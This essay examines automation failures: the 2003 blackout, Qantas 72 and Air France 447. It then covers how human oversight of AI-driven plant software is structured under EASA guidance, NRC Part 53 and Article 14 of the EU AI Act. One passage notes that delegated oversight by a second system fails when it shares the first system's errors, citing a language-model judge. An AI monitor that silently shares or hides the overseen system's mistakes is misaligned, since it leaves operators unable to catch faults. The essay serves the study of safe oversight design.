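On August 14, 2003, a blackout left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* traces its start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy lost three high-voltage lines in 36 minutes after each touched an overgrown tree. FirstEnergy's operators did not notice the failures because their alarm software had stopped working and they had received no warning that it had.

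| Time | What happened | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalled | They received no warning |
| 14:27 | A line shared with a neighbouring utility tripped and reconnected | The neighbour phoned at 14:32, but they had no alarm and dismissed the report |
| 15:05 | The first line failed, at 44% of its rated load | They did not notice |
| 15:32 | The second line failed, at 88% | They did not notice |
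| 15:41 | The shared line failed for good, at 93% of its emergency rating | One operator told computer staff at 15:42 that nothing was updating |
| 16:06 | A fourth line failed and the blackout spread | At 15:56 they still thought the trouble lay outside their network |

The alarm program had stalled on a single alarm, and new data piled up behind it. When the main server failed at 14:41, its software, including the stalled program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. A backup server protects against a broken computer but not against a fault in the program that both computers run.

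The server failures triggered an automatic page to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08 and saw all the expected programs running. They did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving, and the alarm program was still frozen. Some chart recorders in the control room had drawn flat lines while the servers were down, but the Task Force found no sign that anyone had noticed.

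The operators did not know that the alarm system had stopped working, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that the network was healthy. When the neighbouring utility called again at 15:19 to confirm the 14:27 trip, an operator replied that there had been no alarms and so there was no problem. This resembles the complacency that psychologists have measured in the laboratory, except that here the system the operators relied on had stopped. The operators of a nuclear power station also called repeatedly about voltage spikes. The rest of the control system was still collecting valid measurements, so an operator who knew about the failure could have checked the lines by hand, though slowly.

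The second failure was in a computer model. MISO, the organisation that oversaw the regional grid, used a state estimator, which combines measurements with a model of the network to calculate voltages and flows across it. A second program then calculates what would happen if another line or power station failed. At 12:15, the estimator's results disagreed badly with the measurements because the model included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected the model, but he had switched off the estimator's automatic run, which normally happened every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

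Colleagues discovered this at about 14:40, but the estimator still could not produce a usable result. Another line, in southern Ohio, had failed at 14:02, but the model still showed it as working. An engineer suspected the right line by 15:09, but an operator mistakenly told him it was in service. They did not phone to check until about 15:29. The estimator produced a good result at 15:41 and was running automatically again at 16:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

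The disagreement between the model and the measurements was a residual, and it correctly indicated that something had changed. But the estimator treated the list of working lines as certain, just as de Kleer and Williams assumed that their model was correct, so it could not trace the disagreement to a failed line. A program that treated each line's status as uncertain could have searched for the line whose loss best explained the readings. A better model would also have recognised the failure of the first line FirstEnergy lost. MISO received signals that that line's circuit breakers had opened, but the software did not connect the breakers to a line, and MISO learned of the failure only that evening.

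Even a perfect warning would have left operators little time. After 15:05, the network could no longer safely withstand the loss of the second line. The rules allowed 30 minutes to correct such a condition, but the second line failed after 26 minutes. By about 15:46, the only remedy that might have worked was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, more than a fifth of the area's peak that year. An operator would have had to black out many customers deliberately, based on a computer's prediction of a worse outage.

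A much simpler check could have gained more time. If a program had sent a test alarm every minute and sounded a buzzer when it did not come through, the operators would have known by about 14:15 that the alarms had failed, 50 minutes before the first line failed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's earlier report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, found that FirstEnergy had no procedures for keeping operators informed about whether their monitoring tools were working. The final recommendations included better real-time tools, more emergency training, and protecting operators from retaliation when they cut off customers to save the network.

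### Qantas 72, 2008: acting on false readings

On October 7, 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending false readings. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the crew received warnings that they were flying both too slowly and too fast. Two minutes after the first false reading, the flight control computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw people who were not wearing seat belts against the ceiling. A second, weaker dive followed within three minutes. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 seriously. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, explains how the computers came to act on false data.

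The computers used the angle at which the wing meets the air, called the angle of attack, to prevent a stall, in which the wing loses lift. Each of the three units supplied one value for this angle. The computers normally averaged the values from units 1 and 2 and compared all three for consistency. If unit 1 or 2 disagreed with the others, the computers kept the previous value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next values from the two units.

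This filter blocked a single false spike and nearly all repeated ones, but it let a second spike through if that spike was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ended. Before the first dive, unit 1 reported 50.6 degrees at that moment. The computers averaged this with unit 2's correct reading of a degree or two, got 26 degrees, and lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening.

Taking the middle of the three values, as the computers did for most other quantities, would have rejected the spike. The designers made an exception for angle of attack because of where the sensors sat on the aircraft. The ATSB also lists checks that "in hindsight" would have prevented or reduced the problem, such as a limit on how fast a reading may change and a comparison with the aircraft's pitch, the angle of its nose above the horizon. In level flight, pitch and angle of attack are nearly equal,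 so an angle-of-attack reading of 50 degrees in an aircraft flying almost level gives a very large residual.

The crew could have prevented the first dive only by switching off the air data part of unit 1 within two minutes. The fault message named a different part of the unit, and nothing suggested that the flight controls were at risk. The ATSB concluded that neither this crew nor most others could reasonably have been expected to switch it off in time. Eight days after the accident, Airbus issued a procedure for this fault. When another Qantas A330 had the same failure that December, its crew switched off the air data part after 28 seconds. Those pilots did not have to diagnose the fault because the procedure was based on a diagnosis that investigators and engineers had already made.

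Airbus also replaced the filter. The new one has no 1.2-second gap and rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if its readings keep jumping. The investigators never found what started the false readings. They considered a software error and radio interference unlikely, and could not tell whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip. They advised designers to test how a critical system responds to many kinds of input in every mode, especially when it switches modes.

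The Boeing 737 MAX had a weaker safeguard. Its MCAS software could repeatedly push the nose down based on one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. False readings triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In both the Airbus and Boeing designs, one faulty source could trigger software that had been given control. But the Airbus computers switched to a mode with fewer automatic functions after the second dive, while MCAS kept pushing the nose down. Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and deactivates MCAS if they disagree, because a disagreement reveals a fault but not which sensor has it.

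### Air France 447, 2009: control handed back

On June 1, 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed and, unlike on the Qantas flight, correctly rejected the false data. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 UTC, while the captain was on a rest break, and the other two pilots had to fly by hand while working out what had failed.

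The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people on board. The ice had cleared within about a minute, so the original fault was gone for most of the fall.

The stall warning made the diagnosis harder. The software treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots, a speed at which an airliner is normally on the ground. During the stall, the measured speed fell that low, so the software rejected true readings and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning came back.

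A model could have identified the original fault almost at once. The speed on the captain's display dropped from about 275 knots to 60 within seconds. Losing that much speed in five seconds would take a deceleration of more than 2 g, which everyone on board would have felt, so the reading had to be wrong. A model could also have estimated the true speed from the aircraft's weight and angle of attack. The aircraft's computers detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the cockpit screens mainly listed the functions that had stopped working. French investigators named the lack of a clear message about the airspeed as one of the causes.

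The pilots could have kept a safe speed without diagnosing the ice by following the standard procedure for unreliable airspeed, which is to set a known pitch and engine thrust until the instruments recover. They did not use it, and had practised it only at low altitude. The accident fits Bainbridge's argument about lost skill, though these pilots may never have acquired the skill. The investigators recommended training in manual flying and stalls at high altitude. They also asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display, and to review the conditions under which the stall warning stops.

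### Reading accident reports with hindsight

Investigators know the outcome and have far more time than the people they write about. The Task Force spent thousands of hours building a simulation with more than 57,000 transmission lines and matching it to measurements at over 1,500 places, to establish whether the North American network was still secure at 15:05. FirstEnergy's operators had minutes, on an afternoon that everyone involved had considered fairly typical. The conclusion looks obvious from a list of the phone calls they received because a reader of the list already knows which calls mattered.

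Hindsight also affects what counts as a cause. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry body that set reliability standards, attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations rather than to events such as "the alarm processor failed". This makes sense for a body that wants utilities to change how they work. But a researcher who sorts accidents by cause would record human error after reading NERC's report, and might record a software failure after reading the timeline.

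### Faults that people handled quietly

The unit that failed on Qantas 72 had failed in the same way on the same aircraft two years earlier. In September 2006, the crew noticed an intermittent fault light, switched off the air data part of the unit after 30 minutes and continued the flight. Maintenance staff tested the unit, found no further problem and left it in service. The ATSB considers this reasonable, because minor equipment faults are common and nothing suggested a danger to the flight controls. Of the three known cases of this failure, only Qantas 72 caused injuries, and without it the 2006 fault would probably have remained an entry in a maintenance log.

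Similar cases preceded the other air accidents. The day before Lion Air 610 crashed, another crew flying the same aircraft encountered the same fault, switched off the motor that MCAS used and reached their destination. French investigators studied about a dozen earlier flights that had lost airspeed readings at high altitude, and those crews had kept control.

Accident reports are a poor guide to how often people or software misread a fault, because they do not give the total number of faults. Suppose operators deal with 10,000 faults, misdiagnose 1 percent of them, and one misdiagnosis in ten causes an accident. Investigators would write ten reports, and every one would describe a wrong diagnosis, although the operators had been right 99 percent of the time. A reader could not tell from the reports alone whether the operators were wrong 1 percent of the time or half the time.

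Aviation records flight hours, so accident rates can be calculated. The ATSB counted one pitch-down accident in 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft, a rate of 3.6 per 100 million hours. This meets the certification limit for such a hazard, which is 10 per 100 million hours. But a rate based on one event is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 20 per 100 million hours, so the true rate could be twice the limit.

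Better records of minor faults would help investigators. Manufacturers usually hear about a problem only when an airline removes the unit and sends it back, and airline databases often do not record which individual unit was involved. The ATSB recommends recording every reported performance problem for each safety-critical unit. If the records also described what the crew saw and did, investigators could compare crews who handled a fault successfully with crews who did not.

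## Rules and operators' accounts: what oversight stays with people

A company that lets software act on a plant still has to decide what people will do about the software's mistakes. People can approve each action, veto it within a time limit, watch and intervene, set limits beforehand, or review the actions afterwards.

| Form of oversight | What the person must know | Time available |
|---|---|---|
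| Approving each action | Whether the diagnosis is right and the action suits it | As long as the plant can wait |
| Vetoing within a time limit | The same | Until the limit runs out |
| Watching and intervening | What the plant is doing and what the software should be doing | From the first sign of a mistake until it does harm |
| Setting limits beforehand | Which actions could do harm, and in what conditions | Days or weeks, before any fault |
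| Reviewing afterwards | What the software did and what was really wrong | Days or weeks, but too late to prevent harm |

Approving and vetoing require the same check, but they work differently when the operator is busy. Suppose a check takes five minutes and the software proposes three actions at once. If each needs approval, the third waits 15 minutes. If each takes effect after 12 minutes unless the operator objects, the third takes effect before the operator has finished checking it.

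An operator who only watches gets no proposal to check, so they have to notice the system's mistakes from the readings. To do this, they must follow the plant for the whole shift, because an operator who loses track of it may need 15 to 30 minutes to catch up.

Limits set beforehand need no attention from operators during a fault, but they can block correct actions. In the tank example, software that mistook a faulty level sensor for a blocked valve opened the outlet valve about 12 percent wider. A limit of 10 percent would have stopped this adjustment, but it would also have stopped it if the valve really had been blocked and the adjustment had been correct.

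A later review can find a lasting error, such as the faulty sensor, if someone measures the real level.

### Process plants: independent protection and alarms

IEC 61511, the international standard for protective systems in process plants, sets limits beforehand by requiring enough separation between the protective system and ordinary control that a failure in one does not compromise the other. If supervisory software cannot change or disable a trip (an automatic shutdown), the trip still works after a wrong diagnosis, and the plant can shut down safely even if nobody notices the mistake.

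But the software can still reduce the safety margin. If a plant reaches a trip limit once in ten years and the trip fails once in 100 demands, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. If wrong actions by the software bring the plant to the limit once a year, an accident happens about once in 100 years, although the trip is as reliable as before. The trip also needs its own instruments, since a trip that reads the same faulty level sensor as the software will fail to detect the same danger.

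Alarm standards rely on the operator. ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, define an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. Engineers have to work out in advance what the operator should do for each alarm. This works better for a high drum level than for a message from a diagnostic program. If a message such as "the valve is probably stuck" calls for action, it counts towards the ten or so alarms that a person can handle in ten minutes. Engineers also cannot prepare a specific response to a fault that nobody has listed. With listed faults, the risk is that the diagnosis is wrong and the operator takes the wrong action by following the procedure.

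### Nuclear power: reactors that need less from operators

US rules for existing nuclear power stations require a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor is running. In March 2026 the NRC announced a second set of rules, Part 53, for new types of reactor. Part 53 is optional and took effect on April 29, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

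PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* reports that Part 53 allows smaller crews, remote operation and "generally licensed" operators. A general licence covers everyone who meets set conditions, so the regulator does not need to license each person separately. The rules also introduce "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", plants that can limit the effects of an accident without human action.

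This approach bases the case for safety on the reactor's design instead of the operator's attention. If a reactor shuts down and cools itself whatever people do, a missed alarm may cost the owner money but should not cause a radiation release. The reactor still needs a crew, and an applicant that wants a smaller or remote one has to show that its design justifies it. Few refineries could make the same case, because flammable liquid stays in the vessels after the plant stops.

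### Aviation: six levels of authority

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, classifies AI by how much authority the person keeps. Its 2024 guidance builds on the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues and defines six levels:

| Level | What the software does | Person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the person choose an action | Full |
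| 2A | Acts automatically, while the person can check every decision and intervene | Full |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself, while the person can intervene in every action | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while the person can override it after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None |

Level 2A covers both assistance and delegated control. It includes software that carries out a pilot's decision and software that continues an automatic landing unless the pilot aborts it. At Level 3A, for example, a person supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert.

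EASA writes that at Level 2 the person "consistently remains accountable for the operations". At Level 2B, that includes some decisions the software makes. This is fair only if the person really can intervene in every action, as the definition requires. The pilots of Qantas 72 had no realistic chance to intervene before the first dive. That aircraft used conventional software, which the guidance does not cover, but a learned program could leave a crew in the same position.

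The guidance did not settle accountability for Level 3. In September 2026, EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that regulators ask applicants who is responsible under advanced automation and whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

In June, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that covers Level 3 for the first time. The draft also extends the guidance from machine learning to symbolic AI, which reasons from written-out knowledge, so it could apply to diagnostic programs like Livingstone. mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes two kinds of oversight in the draft. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent system imitates a watchful person. EASA intends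 both kinds to satisfy the EU's legal requirement for human oversight.

Remote oversight fails if the software does not detect its own mistake, because then nobody gets an alert. Delegated oversight does not depend on people staying attentive, but it is harder to call it "human" oversight. It also fails if the second system shares the first one's errors, as the language-model judge in OperAItor did.

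The 2024 guidance and the June draft are not binding. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to add these specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. For now, EASA's guidance keeps machine learning out of the most safety-critical functions.

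### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit duty of human oversight. Under Article 14, whose text the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, the supplier of a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it to:

- monitor the system and detect anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
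- stop the system in a safe state

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists much the same abilities as the article's key requirements. Most of them depend on a person noticing that something is wrong. An operator must recognise a wrong diagnosis before reversing it, and cannot do so from the readings alone if two faults produce identical readings.

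The stop button is also of limited use in a plant, because stopping the supervisory software does not stop the plant. The operator may be left to run the plant manually with a fault that nobody has diagnosed, as happened to the pilots of Air France 447 when the autopilot disconnected.

Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including critical infrastructure. For safety components of regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028. Systems in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private electricity company that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for decades without meeting Article 14.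 The exemption does not make clear whether routine corrections to a plant model could together count as a significant change.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the infrastructure covered as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Refineries and chemical plants are not listed by name. Their software could still count as high-risk by another route, described in draft European Commission guidelines, if it is a safety component of a product that needs independent assessment.

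Even on the list, only safety components count. Under the 2026 amendment, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An explanatory passage adds that software used only for user assistance, optimisation or automation does not meet the first condition.

Software that restores power after a line fault might qualify as a safety component under the second condition, because if it placed the fault in the wrong section, it could send current into a fallen line. Its supplier could argue that it exists to shorten outages, which is a matter of service. A program that only recommends switching is harder to classify, because its mistakes do harm only if an operator acts on them. Yet Article 14 warns about automation bias especially in systems that give people recommendations. A narrow reading of "safety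 component" would exclude many of the programs for which that warning matters most.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* also relaxed a separate duty to train staff. Companies must now support their employees' understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Act still requires companies using high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

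Lawyers disagree with parts of the AI Act's approach to oversight. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act places the duty concerning automation bias mainly on suppliers, and so neglects causes in the design and the working context. It also questions how anyone could enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias. In the laboratory, many of the AutoCAMS students followed a wrong diagnosis despite a warning, which supports this criticism. *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, points out that the Act requires built-in limits, which the software cannot override, only "where appropriate". For faults that develop quickly, such limits would protect people better than a warning.

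### What people in these jobs report

EASA asked aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. On average they rated their acceptance at 4.4 out of 7, and about two thirds rejected at least one use. Their main concerns included accountability, safety and the limits of AI performance. They also feared that people would lose knowledge and skills if AI took over their tasks. A strong majority wanted close regulation.

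The two-thirds figure may suggest more hostility than there was. If each person had a 13 percent chance of rejecting each of the eight uses, independently of the others, about two thirds would still have rejected at least one. More importantly, the uses were hypothetical, so the answers show what aviation professionals expect and fear, but not how often they check a real program's advice or who gets blamed when it is wrong.

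Accounts from control rooms are more scattered. They include an operator's remark repeated by a podcast guest, the licensed operators' ratings in the nuclear simulator experiment, and a workload analysis that Aker BP made before the Yggdrasil field began operating. In none of these cases did anyone ask operators whether they had been held responsible for a decision made by software. Researchers could usefully ask this of crews who work with such software every day, and compare their answers with records of the advice they received.

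Interviews alone would miss some of the most important mistakes. The AutoCAMS students who opened every necessary reading without taking it in could honestly have told an interviewer that they had checked the aid. Operators can report much more reliably on things they notice, such as too many alarms or pressure to keep a plant running.

Written rules are similarly limited. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists and that operators attended a course, but neither shows that a tired operator would recognise a wrong diagnosis in time. At Yggdrasil, only an audit revealed what the company had not tested.

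### Safeguard or scapegoat

A 2003 design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires automated systems to keep the user in command, because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and automation can fail.

People who are already responsible for a system should have power over it, but this argument does not justify making someone responsible for software they cannot control. A stronger argument for human oversight is that automation can fail, and people can use information that the model lacks. An operator can look into a tank, for example, and a Lion Air crew overcame the MCAS fault the day before the crash.

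Critics reply that a person with final authority often cannot use it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for an accident as the front of a car absorbs the impact. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, one expert complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is watching it. Even the FAA's standard allows automation to overrule the user when the user has no time to decide.

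The AutoCAMS experiments give a rough idea of how much protection a person adds. In the first, 24 of 42 students rejected the wrong diagnosis, and in the second, 77 of 88 did. Their checks therefore cut the number of wrong diagnoses accepted by factors of about 2 and 8. A trip that fails once in 100 demands cuts the number of accidents by a factor of 100. A person is therefore a real safeguard but a weak one compared with good protective equipment, even with clear readings and enough time to check them, as the students had.

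Whether an operator should be responsible for a decision depends on the fault. An operator who has 50 minutes and a gauge to inspect can fairly be blamed for approving a wrong action, but 30 seconds is too short to check anything, so approval becomes a formality. If two faults give identical readings, extra time helps only if someone can inspect the equipment. When the operator has too little time or no way to tell the faults apart, naming them as the decision-maker assigns blame without making the plant safer. The company should then rely on limits set beforehand or on an automatic shutdown.

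A company that counts its operators as a safeguard could test them as it tests its trips. The FAA standard requires developers to test automation in its failure modes and with representative users. A plant could give 20 crews a convincing but wrong diagnosis in a simulator and count how many reject it in time. If 12 did, the estimated success rate would be 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 36 to 81 percent. The company would still learn more from this imprecise estimate than from a signature on a procedure.
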